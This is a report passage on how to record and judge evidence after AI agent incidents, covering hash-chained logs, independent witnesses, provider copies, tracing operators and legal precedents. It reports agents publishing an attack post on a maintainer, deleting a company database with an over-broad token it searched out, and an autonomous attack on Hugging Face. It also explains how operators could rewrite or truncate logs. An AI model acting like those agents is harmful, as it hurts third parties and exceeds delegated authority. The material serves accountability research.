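The model provider decides how much of the model's reasoning reaches the log. According to the OpenClaw study, the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypted data instead of the full text. The study also cites tests, some by the providers themselves, in which models frequently failed to mention cues that had shaped their answers. So an operator's hint could lead an agent to attack someone without appearing in the agent's stated reasons. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder, partly because it varies between model versions and partly because providers may forbid customers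 to log it.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, keep the reasoning but refuse to treat it as evidence of a cause. They would rather rerun the recorded events many times with one element removed. The effect of an element X is

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X)

If the harm follows in 98 of 100 reruns with the operator's message and in 95 of 100 without it, the message made little difference. If the harm follows in only 4 of 100 reruns without the message, it depended almost entirely on the message. The reruns must use the same model that was running at the time, but providers sometimes change hosted models without notice. In that case, Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim.

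A rerun also can help show only what caused the harm, not whether the operator approved it. An operator who reads his agent's finished plan and types "nice" has approved the plan, even if his message changed nothing.

### Making changes detectable

Unless something prevents it, an operator can open a log and delete a line. Numbering the entries makes a gap visible, but he can renumber the rest. A hash chain goes further by including in each entry the hash of the one before, so that the hash of entry n is

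h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

where H is a method such as SHA-256. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping digital documents.

Here is a log with five entries. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| No. | Time | Entry | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Operator: fix the open bugs in star-data | none | 7f3a |
| 2 | 09:40 | Agent opens a pull request, which the maintainer rejects | 7f3a | c91e |
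| 3 | 10:05 | Operator: publish something cruel about the maintainer | c91e | 20bd |
| 4 | 10:20 | Agent publishes the post | 20bd | e456 |
| 5 | 10:30 | Agent reports that the post is online | e456 | 8a07 |

Suppose the operator deletes entry 3 and hands over the other four. The entry numbers then jump from 2 to 4. Entry 4 also gives the previous entry's hash as 20bd, but entry 2, which now comes before it, has the hash c91e. An investigator can tell that an entry is missing between 09:40 and 10:20, just before the attack, though she can't recover its text from the hash.

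A more careful operator deletes entry 3, renumbers the last two entries and runs a program that recomputes everything from that point in a fraction of a second.

| No. | Time | Entry | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Operator: fix the open bugs in star-data | none | 7f3a |
| 2 | 09:40 | Agent opens a pull request, which the maintainer rejects | 7f3a | c91e |
| 3 | 10:20 | Agent publishes the post | c91e | b3d2 |
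| 4 | 10:30 | Agent reports that the post is online | b3d2 | 51fc |

An operator can rewrite a log so that every number and hash in it is correct. Someone who has only the rewritten log cannot tell that it was changed. A signature does not help if the operator holds the signing key, because he can sign the new version too. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for software that screens genetic designs, acknowledges that its own hash chain has the same weakness. It adds that cutting off the end of a log is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

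The remedy is to give an outsider the latest hash and the number of entries while the log is still growing. If a timestamp service had received "3 entries, 20bd" at 10:10, the rebuilt log would not match, because its third hash is b3d2. But if the first deposit was not due until 18:00, the operator could have rebuilt the chain at any time before then. The operator has until the next deposit to rewrite new entries, so an agent that can do harm within minutes needs deposits every few minutes.

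An operator could also keep two logs from the start, one true and one sanitized, deposit hashes of both, and later produce whichever suits him. Bindschaedler and colleagues require each recorder to announce in advance the single account it will use for deposits, and they treat a second, conflicting deposit for the same period as evidence of cheating.

A Merkle tree makes it possible to check one entry without going through the whole log. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, the root. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d,

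root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the operator shows the entry together with d and H(a, b), and anyone can recompute the root. For a log of 1,024 entries, the proof needs ten hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a 3-kilobyte proof is enough for a log of 80 million events, and notes that similar trees already protect billions of website certificates.

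All this takes little money or time. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built makes a tree from every 100 entries, combines its root with the previous deposit, and places the result on a public blockchain. The deposits for 100,000 entries cost $2.30. Recording took about 48 millionths of a second per entry, and in tests on artificial workloads the checks caught every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history. They think a blockchain is worth using mainly when two sides have not agreed beforehand on an outsider they both trust. Operators are usually in this position because they can't know whom their agents will harm, although a court might accept a reputable timestamp service.

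A deposited hash does not preserve the log. If the operator wipes the machine, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, an outsider has no log to compare with the hash.

### When the operator keeps the log

Few agent developers have adopted even these measures. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs as 0 (no protection), 1 (append-only), 2 (hash-chained) or 3 (signed). Only two approaches in its survey had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Even with such protection, an operator who runs the logging software can decide what goes into the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log inside the operator's own domain of trust "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

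*HANSARD* starts from the assumption that "the record is produced by the suspects". Its design places separate recorders, called witnesses, at five points an agent has to pass to act: calling the model, using a tool, messaging another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task. Each witness numbers and chains its own entries and continuously publishes its latest hash, so others can detect a missing entry as soon as the next one arrives. Protected hardware keeps the signing keys out of the agents' reach.

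Before the agent starts, whoever deploys it also signs and publishes a list of the channels the witnesses cover and the known channels they don't. A court can then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing. The list could be as simple as an operator's declaration on the first day that he instructs the agent only through one Telegram account and one personality file, in which case an instruction from anywhere else would break his declaration.

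Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can defeat a dishonest recorder who controls everything inside one organisation. The most it can do is produce contradictions between his records and somebody else's. They therefore grade findings by the evidence behind them:

- E0 is a story pieced together from an ordinary trace. It can suggest hypotheses and is not evidence.
- E1 requires one witness's sealed record, with proof that nobody altered it and that no numbered entry is missing. It supports a description of what the witness recorded.
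- E2 adds reruns of the kind described above and supports a claim about causes.
- E3 adds confirmation by independent witnesses in separate organisations. Only this grade supports naming a responsible person or company.

A standard OpenClaw installation would reach only E0, however detailed its files are. The scale applies to accusations, and the paper sets no grade for clearing someone. But an operator who says he gave no order is asking others to trust a log he kept himself, so he needs an independent witness just as much. *HANSARD* is still only a design, and its cost at full scale is unknown.

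A narrower proposal comes from Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, who define agent non-repudiation formally. Somebody first fixes a rule D that selects the actions the log must cover, such as tool calls or messages. For every action x(k) that D selects, the log must contain an entry that binds together

- the identity of the agent that performed it
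- its inputs and outputs, as observed at the time
- its position in the order of events

Afterwards, if anyone, including the agent or its operator, denies or alters any of the three, a checking program will reject the log and locate the changed entry. The log must also be complete "by construction", meaning that an action cannot take effect until its entry is in the log. Telling the agent to log its own actions is not enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry.

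Keita and Homan have built K-Veritas, a program that works this way. An outside server signs the start of a session together with the rule D. Software records each covered action before releasing it, and the server signs the end of the session. The server receives only hashes.

This definition mainly stops people from denying things that happened, such as an operator denying that his agent published a post. To prove that he never ordered the post, the operator would need a rule D that also covers incoming instructions, so that the agent could not receive a message before the log contained it. K-Veritas's developers also say that it cannot withstand someone who controls the operating system, as an operator normally does on his own machine.

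### Entries that nobody wrote

Zhao and colleagues prove that hashing, signing or depositing a log cannot ensure that it is complete. In one possible history, the agent sent three emails, each with permission, and logged all of them. In another, it also sent a fourth email without permission and did not log it. Both histories produce the same log, including the hashes. A method of reading the log that never makes mistakes must therefore leave undecided which history occurred.

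The argument also applies to orders. An operator who gave no order and one who gave an order by an unlogged route, such as editing a file by hand, can produce identical logs. Deposits prove only that the entries have not changed since the operator deposited them.

In another invented case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing mail, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the same account. Nobody can yet tell which, but without the gateway's record nobody would have known about the fourth email.

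Zhao and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim about an agent first state the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, and who writes each record. "I never told it to do that" is missing these details. A checkable version might be that between 1 and 31 March the operator never told the agent, through a message, file edit or scheduled task, to write about a named person, and that both his transcripts and the model provider's copies confirm this.

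The provider's copies are particularly useful because almost every order reaches the agent through the text that the model receives, whether it comes from a chat message, a hand-edited personality file, a scheduled task or a sentence planted on a web page. A complete record of that text would therefore contain the order, though it might not show who wrote the sentence on the web page. It would not show the operator's role if he logged in to the agent's account and wrote the post himself, or if he trained his own model to behave badly.

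Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how well such an outside record works in harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and also write the log. They audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made it falsify its log as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

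Logs can lose material even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, another harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had gaps that nobody could detect from the log.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one item in logs and tested whether AI models and human volunteers would notice. One model noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the untouched logs. Another noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the untouched logs. Three volunteers reviewed each log, and a majority noticed the alteration in 37% of the altered logs.

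Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers recorded all traffic between the harness and the model in a place the harness could not reach, and software compared this record with the harness's own log in both directions. On the GPT-5.5 runs, for which the rules were fixed beforehand, the software found 64 of 66 alterations. In 84 untouched logs, it never flagged genuine content as invented. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, far simpler than weeks of agent work. An operator who runs the second recorder can falsify its record too, so it matters a lot that someone else holds a copy.

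### Copies that other companies hold

Dai and colleagues checked their outside record of the GPT-5.5 runs against OpenAI's stored copies. They retrieved all 708 model calls, and every one matched byte for byte. But they fetched each call by its ID, and a dishonest operator could leave some IDs off the list. To prove the list is complete, an operator would also need every provider they used to confirm how many calls their account made in the period.

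Platforms and online services receive the agent's requests, so they can keep their own records of what it did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every request it gets from an agent. The receipt contains the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts it so that only the person the agent works for can read it, and publishes it in a public log. An operator can't forge a receipt because he doesn't have the service's key. Figuera admits that an action which involves no outside service leaves no receipt, that a service could collude with an operator, and that services currently have no reason to take part. The receipts would also cover only what the agent did, so evidence of the operator's instructions would have to come from another source.

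Payment companies hold the mandates and receipts described earlier. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, one of the new payment schemes Blackburn and colleagues mention, lets merchants authenticate an agent, so merchants' records may identify which agent visited.

These copies are much more useful together, and an investigator could match them using the shared task reference that Luitel proposed for cases like the unwanted shirt. Engineers already use trace identifiers to follow one operation through many computers. The task reference would not by itself give the agent any authority. The provider would sign a record that ties the reference to the user's account, the agent and the approved limits. A second agent that took over part of the work would have to keep the same reference.

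Luitel wants the reference to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved, because even a random number can link a person's activities. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would generally require agents that act for a user under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not require them to link those records across companies. A search for one task's reference cannot show that an operator never gave an order, because it finds only the records that carry that reference and would miss an order he gave as part of another task.

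### What operators can export today

Anthropic's Compliance API lets Enterprise customers export their chats, and it now also covers two agent products, Cowork and Claude Code. For each session, it returns a transcript from Anthropic's servers with the prompts, responses and tool activity, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. This is close to what an operator needs, because the transcript does not come from his own disk. He should still let the investigator fetch it directly, since he could edit a file he downloads.

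The operator also needs to have switched the tool on. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, only the organisation's Primary Owner can do this, and the Primary Owner can also switch it off again. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, a simpler export of audit logs covers the last 180 days but omits the titles and content of chats, which Primary Owners can export separately. The events that Anthropic lists for its activity records include the creation of an API key, the creation or deletion of a Claude Code agent, and access to customer data by an Anthropic employee. These entries could help an operator show that he had no second agent or key at Anthropic.

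For developers who connect their own programs to Claude, the tool records only logins, settings and similar events, not exchanges with the model, and nothing from before they enabled it, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*. Self-run agents such as OpenClaw often reach their models through this kind of access, so the hobbyists who most need evidence to support their account are likely to find no conversations to export. OpenAI can evidently return stored developer calls, as the 708 from GPT-5.5 show, if the customer kept the calls' identification numbers.

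Records can also be split between two places. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Expands Claude Compliance API With 28 Enterprise Security Integrations* (2026) reports that with Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's servers run the agent's main loop, while the tools can run on the customer's systems under the customer's audit logging. An investigator would then want both sets of records, and the customer could alter only the set on its own systems.

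### Tracing an agent to its operator

None of these copies helps an injured person who doesn't know whose agent it was. In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator came forward voluntarily. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find an operator who doesn't come forward, if the agent uses a model on a provider's servers.

The injured person reports the incident to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a reply to one of its messages, and notes the time. It then asks model providers to search their logs from a short period around that time for the marker. The provider that finds it can trace the log to an account, then warn the account's owner, suspend the account or respond to a legal order. Because the provider does the searching,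 the authority doesn't see anyone else's conversations.

Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into conversations. Some agents summarise or rewrite what they read before it reaches the model, which can destroy an exact code, so the researchers also tried combinations of five subtler features, such as topic and style. A provider that required three matching features in conversations, or four on web pages and in hacking exercises, recovered 96% to 97% of the marked sessions. It also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations and 10.6% of unmarked web pages. If 2,000 conversations were under way at the time, about 30 unmarked ones would match, so the matches are only candidates for a human to review. An operator who deliberately rewrites what his agent reads can lower the recovery rate considerably, though his agent also performed worse in some tests.

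A 2026 case shows why a faster route would help. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI.

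The method fails if the operator runs the model on his own hardware, and if he switches providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, the authority would have to ask several of them. It also identifies only the account, not whether anyone ordered the harmful action. Still, an honest operator might welcome such a trace. If he produces a log that contains no such order, the other side can question whether it comes from the agent that did the harm or from a better-behaved one. A marker that appears in both his log and the provider's copy is good evidence that it is the right log.

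## Judging the evidence after an incident

A judge, an insurer, a platform's abuse team or the injured person may have to decide whether an operator approved what his agent did. They seldom get one complete record. More often they have a signed permission from one place, a token record from another and a log with gaps in it. Some of this evidence lasts only a day, so the order of work matters:

1. Preserve every record, including those that other companies hold.
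2. Verify the signatures, hashes and timestamps.
3. Check completeness by comparing the records with outside copies.
4. Compare the harmful act with the intent record and the token's scope.
5. Look for anything the operator did later that amounts to acceptance.
6. State what is still unknown.

It helps to start by writing down exactly what the operator denies, because proving "I never told it to write about her" requires different records than proving "I never saw the post."

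### Preserving the records

British police had rules for digital evidence long before AI agents existed. Horsman (2020), in *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, notes that the four principles of the Association of Chief Police Officers have hardly changed in over ten years and are still among the most cited advice. Under these principles, nobody should alter data that a court may rely on. Anyone who has to open the original data must be competent to do so and able to explain what they did. Investigators should record every step, so that an independent person can repeat the work and get the same result. The person in charge is responsible for all of this. In practice, an investigator copies the disk, computes a hash of the copy and works on a second copy.

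A running agent makes the evidence harder to judge because it can rewrite its own files during the investigation. Asking it what happened adds new entries to the transcript, and the answer is only an explanation written afterward. It is better to suspend the agent's virtual machine, save a snapshot of it, and cancel the agent's credentials at the services that issued them. This lets an operator stop the agent quickly, to avoid ratifying the harm, without destroying evidence that might clear him.

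Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that he asked GitHub to keep the agent's account so that a public record would survive. An investigator should send similar requests on the first day to the model provider, the code host, the payment companies and anyone else with a copy. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, while one of Anthropic's exports goes back 180 days and AP2 sets no retention period. The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short compared with how long intruders stay undetected and lawsuits take. They suggest keeping the hashes for years, even if the content is deleted sooner. The hash can then confirm that a copy found later is genuine.

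### Verifying what there is

Software can check signatures and hashes in seconds. The investigator should get the public key from someone other than the person whose record is being checked, find out who could use the private key at the time, and compare each hash with a copy that an outsider has held since before the dispute.

A failed hash check is suspicious, but it can have an innocent cause. Shambaugh inferred that MJ Rathbun's operator had written his statement in a word processor because it had curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had plain ones. If a word processor changed the apostrophes in a log this way, the hash would no longer match, even though every word was intact. The investigator should ask for the original file before accusing anyone.

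A log also mixes different kinds of evidence. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in policing, distinguishes recordings of human action from the direct output of a computer process. An operator's message in a chat log is a recording, but a sentence in the agent's memory file such as "the operator is happy for me to answer critics on the blog" is output, because the model wrote it. That sentence may explain why the agent went ahead, but the investigator still has to look for a message in which the operator agreed, and there may not be one.

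### Checking completeness

The investigator should compare the operator's log with outside copies in both directions. If the model provider has a message that the log lacks, the log is incomplete. If the log has a message that the provider lacks, somebody may have invented it, or the agent may have been using a second provider. The investigator should ask the operator for a list of every account the agent used, then ask the providers how many calls each account made.

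How much this check can establish depends largely on what the operator set up before the incident. If nothing outside the agent's reach sealed the records as they were created, Sardianos and colleagues limit every later finding to E0, their lowest grade, however careful the investigation is.

### Comparing the act with the permission

The investigator first has to decide which act is in dispute. The agent MJ Rathbun researched Shambaugh, wrote a post, published it and then linked to it from a comment on matplotlib's page. Its operator had approved blogging in general, so the first three acts were at least arguably permitted, but the investigator has to judge the link separately.

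The next task is to find the instructions in force when the agent acted. These may conflict. For example, a company might have a March rule against deleting anything and a June message asking the agent to clear out old storage volumes. A later and more specific instruction normally overrides an earlier general one, so the June message would probably count as approval for deleting an old volume but not a live one. If no permission, prohibition or limit covers the act, nobody considered it.

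Surapani and colleagues offer a useful test, which is whether a person can trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found that few documented deployments reliably allow all three. At PocketOS, the cloud provider's records could link the deletion to the company's account, but the token allowed far more than anyone at PocketOS says they meant to delegate.

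The comparison becomes harder if several agents took part. Suppose an operator runs three interchangeable agents and one of them publishes an attack. If investigators rerun the events without that agent, another one writes the attack instead, so none of the three seems to have made any difference. Sardianos and colleagues call this attribution laundering and measure it with

ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each)) / v(all)

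where v(all) is the fall in the probability of harm when the rerun leaves out every agent, and v(each) is the fall when it leaves out one. In the example, removing one agent changes nothing, so each v is 0. Removing all three prevents the attack, so v(all) is 1 and ρ is 1. If the three had worked in sequence and the attack had needed every step, each v would be 1 and ρ would be 1 − 3, or −2.

If the value is near 1, the investigator should probably examine what the operator told the whole group instead of looking for one guilty agent. Such a value does not prove bad intent, since engineers also run spare agents for reliability. Nobody has yet calibrated the measure on real incidents.

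### Later acceptance, and what stays unknown

To judge whether the operator accepted the action afterwards, the investigator needs to know when he learned of the harm and what he did next. This includes whether he kept the goods or the money, whether he stopped the agent, and when the services began refusing its requests. Messages from this period are also evidence of what he had wanted earlier. MJ Rathbun's operator says that when the agent reported the angry reactions, his whole reply was "You should act more professional". That would be an odd reply if the agent had just carried out his order.

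The last step is to state the limits of the finding. In a case like this one, a careful finding might be that the copies held by one model provider contain no order to write about Shambaugh, but that they do not cover the operator's accounts with other providers or anything he typed into the blog himself. Sardianos and colleagues apply a similar rule to searches for causes. If investigators find no cause, they should report how far they searched, and nobody should call the result an exoneration.

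Steven Murdoch, a security researcher who has worked for years on disputed card payments, sets a comparable standard for machines in slides on his website, murdoch.is. He argues that a system meant to produce evidence may fail to answer, but may give a wrong answer only if somebody can detect the error. He considers such a system easier to build than a safety-critical one, which has to be right and on time. A log meets his standard if it shows a gap, but not if its hash chain has been rebuilt to hide one.

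### What chip-and-PIN disputes showed

Murdoch's standard comes from a long argument with banks. British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards between 2003 and 2005 and made them mandatory in 2006, according to *How Smartcard Payment Systems Fail* (Anderson, 2014). The chip proves to the bank that the card is genuine. When a customer disputed a payment, the bank could point to a record that somebody had used the real card and the right PIN, and conclude that the customer had either made the payment or been careless with the PIN.

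In 2010 Murdoch, Ross Anderson and two colleagues at Cambridge showed that this conclusion could be false. They put a small device between a card and a shop's terminal, which signalled to the terminal that the card had accepted the PIN, though the card had never received one. A thief could type any four digits, and the receipt would show that the PIN was correct. The card and its cryptographic signature were genuine, but the terminal's record was wrong about the fact that the customer and the bank were disputing. An AP2 mandate could go wrong in the same way if the approval screen showed the user one set of terms and signed another.

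Murdoch and Anderson drew five principles from such disputes in a 2014 paper, *Security Protocols and Evidence*. A blog's review, Financial Cryptography's *Why Dispute Resolution is hard* (2014), sets them out:

- The parties should be able to disclose all the protocol's data and the keys needed to authenticate them, with full documentation and a chain of custody.
- Designers should test the procedures that police, lawyers and expert witnesses will follow, as well as the software.
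- The system should have an open specification, including the threats it is meant to withstand.
- Defeating the system should not also defeat the evidence that somebody defeated it.
- Independent experts should regularly review the procedures for investigating disputes.

AP2 does fairly well on the second and third, since its specification is public and prescribes five checks for disputes. It does worse on the fourth, because no one can tell from the mandates alone that a signed cart differs from what the shop displayed. An ordinary OpenClaw installation fails the fourth completely, because whoever takes over the machine also controls its logs.

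The blog's reviewer objected mainly that full disclosure could let criminals use the courts to extract their victims' financial secrets, and that procedures that depend on expert witnesses are too expensive for most customers. The reviewer wanted evidence that a judge could understand at a glance. Murdoch answered in a comment that even a readable contract leaves technical questions open, such as when somebody signed it and whether they had seen it or could have changed it. He thought that experts were expensive mainly because there was no agreed procedure, so they had to improvise one in each case. For agents, Murdoch's argument seems stronger, because software can compare two logs cheaply once people agree on how to do it, and no judge can notice a missing message at a glance.

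The review also describes *Rahman v Barclays*, a British case in which a fraudster apparently tricked a customer into handing over his card and PIN. For the first of two large transactions, which did not involve the card, Barclays presented no evidence that it had checked who was asking. For the second, it asked security questions but accepted wrong answers. The customer still lost at trial and on appeal because the judges held that his failure to keep the card safe relieved the bank of its duty to authenticate the payments.

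The reviewer calls this an outstanding blunder. Whatever its merits in banking law, it is a poor model for judging an agent's operator. PocketOS may have been careless to leave a powerful token on a disk, and could be liable for negligence, but that carelessness is hardly evidence that anyone approved the deletion. The same applies when an injured person provoked the agent or reported the harm late.

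### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting. Law Gazette reports that the evidence came from a faulty computer system, Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office for branch accounts. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. An Act to quash convictions became law on 24 May 2024, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

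Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying on computer evidence in an English criminal case to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all material times, and that no fault had affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, gives this summary in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, as the Post Office had wanted, and the repeal took effect in 2000. That left a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly or, in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that "the computer is always right", unless there is evidence to the contrary.

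People disagree about how far the presumption caused the wrongful convictions. Chakrabarti argues that in some cases it in effect reversed the burden of proof, because a defendant had to find faults in a system she could not inspect. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the website Post Office Scandal, says that to its author's knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. DIGIT reports that the government believed the injustices came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption would prevent such failures.

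Both explanations can be partly right. A court may assume, without citing any rule, that a computer works, and the assumption is most harmful when the other side is hiding the fault reports. In a case about an agent, it therefore makes sense to demand disclosure before arguing about presumptions. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021) points out that every significant program contains many bugs, and recommends disclosure in two stages. For an agent, the first stage could cover the software's version, its known faults, its logging settings and a list of who could edit the log. If any of that gave grounds for doubt, the second stage could cover the disk image and the provider's copies.

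The presumption that a computer was working properly would do little to support an operator's own log, because a computer can work perfectly while its owner deletes a line from a file. A computer that works properly can also keep an incomplete record. OpenClaw is working as designed when it deletes runtime logs after a day, and so was SWE-agent when it discarded rejected replies without recording them.

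Reform has moved slowly. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence ran from January to 15 April 2025. On 11 February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, then withdrew the amendment. She proposed a revised version on 10 March. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that the government had had long enough, according to Parallel Parliament.

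In the same debate Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed determined to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules rather than legislation. Westminster Brief records that he read from a letter in which she said France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating such evidence. Arbuthnot remarked that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. Chakrabarti withdrew the revised amendment too, which left the presumption in place.

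Court rules may not be able to remove the legal presumption on computer evidence. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the committee might conclude that it can only require more disclosure. It amended the rules again on 29 June, in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, so anyone with a case in England should check the current text. Lord Stockwood, a minister, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

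This concerns criminal trials, but most disputes about agents are likely to be civil. Arbuthnot asked the minister to pursue changes to the civil rules too. The most important question for an injured person came from Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, who asked how somebody could challenge a computer's evidence "without having proper access to the system" that produced it, according to Parallel Parliament.

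### The three designs on four incidents

The table applies signed intent records, delegation tokens and interaction logs to three incidents from earlier sections and one invented incident, as if the operator had adopted each design before the harm. MJ Rathbun's operator and PocketOS mostly had not adopted them. In the invented incident, an operator wants his agent to smear a critic. He types the order into the agent's personality file by hand, waits for the agent to publish the post and then restores the old file.

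| Incident | Design | What it proves | Who could falsify it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted purchase | Signed intent record | The limits that the user's key signed, and whether the purchase met them | Anyone with the key, or a dishonest approval screen | "Do not buy it", which no payment constraint expresses |
| | Delegation token | Whether the agent's own access included paying | The service that issued it | A purchase with a saved card or an old login |
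| | Interaction log | The user's actual words | Whoever keeps the log | Instructions through another channel |
| Attack post | Signed intent record | Whether the operator's key signed this post, if the site required that | Anyone with the key | Whether a general permission to blog covers an attack |
| | Delegation token | Whether the agent could publish there, and whether it used its own identity | The site | What the operator wanted the post to contain |
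| | Interaction log | Any order in the messages, and the operator's habitual replies | The operator | A plan that he saw and silently let go ahead |
| Deleted database | Signed intent record | That a rule against deletion existed, and since when if it has a trusted timestamp | Anyone with the key, who could sign a rule afterwards if there is no timestamp | Whether somebody later lifted the rule |
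| | Delegation token | Which token the agent used and what it allowed | The cloud provider | How the agent got the token |
| | Interaction log | The agent's search for the token, and the messages before it | The company | A hint that an employee gave elsewhere |
| Order off the record | Signed intent record | Only that no signed permission covered the act | Nobody needs to | The order |
| | Delegation token | The most that the order could achieve through that token | Nobody needs to | The order |
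| | Interaction log | That the recorded messages contain no order | Nobody needs to | The order, unless the provider kept the model's full input |

The signed record is the strongest evidence about the purchase because the shop has had its own copy since before the sale. For the database, the cloud provider's token records are the hardest for PocketOS to alter, but only the log could show why the agent had that token. The log matters most for the attack post, but it is also the record the operator can change most easily.

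In the last incident, the operator could be guilty even if all three records are genuine. The altered personality file would appear only in an outside record of everything the model received.

### How much a clean log is worth

The Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics centre in Cambridge, hosted a group of statisticians and lawyers whose report on evidence opens with the principle that "Probability is intrinsic to understanding the impact of evidence." The usual tool is the likelihood ratio. To test whether an operator ordered an act, it divides the chance of seeing the evidence if he gave no order by the chance of seeing it if he did:

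new odds = old odds × P(evidence if not ordered) / P(evidence if ordered)

Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, however impressive it looks.

The example starts with Shambaugh's odds of 75 to 20, or 3.75, for "not ordered" against "ordered". As before, it treats any involvement by the operator as an order. The other numbers below are illustrative guesses, because nobody has measured how often guilty operators produce clean logs.

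| Evidence | Chance if not ordered | Chance if ordered | Ratio | Odds of "not ordered" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | – | – | – | 3.75 | 79% |
| Clean log that the operator could edit | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 85% |
| Clean log that the provider holds | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 67.5 | 99% |
| Perfect log, but 30% of harmful orders are off the record | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 11.25 | 92% |

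In the first column, the chance of a clean log is 0.9 because even an innocent operator's log may have a gap after a crash or an ambiguous message. The chance is 0.6 for a guilty operator who can edit his log, because he will often manage to clean it, though some will forget a copy or run out of time. If the provider holds the log, he cannot clean it, and the chance drops to 0.05.

The last row limits all the rows above it. If 30% of the operators who order harm use a route the log doesn't cover, at least 30% of guilty operators will have a clean log, however good the log is. The ratio then cannot exceed 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and the odds cannot exceed 11.25. For a log kept by the model provider, uncovered routes include using a second provider, running a model at home and writing the post by hand.

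An operator who wants to be believed should therefore work on closing these off-the-record routes once he has a decent log. If only 10% of harmful orders went off the record, the limit on the odds would triple to 33.75. Delegation tokens can help even though they contain no orders. If the agent can publish only with its own token, the website's records distinguish its posts from anything the operator posted under his own login.

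It is easy to count evidence twice in this arithmetic. Ratios can be multiplied only if the records are independent. The operator's log and the provider's log of the same messages are largely one piece of evidence, so multiplying 1.5 by 18 would count it twice. The missing log can also be counted twice. Shambaugh listed the lack of activity logs among his reasons for suspecting the operator, so the starting odds of 3.75 already include it and would have been somewhat higher without it.

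The same figures can also count against an operator. If he could have edited his log, the chance that he still has no clean one to offer is 0.1 if he gave no order and 0.4 if he did. Having no clean log therefore lowers the odds that he gave no order from 3.75 to about 0.94, slightly worse than even. This is probably too harsh for a hobbyist, because many innocent people wipe old machines and never keep logs.

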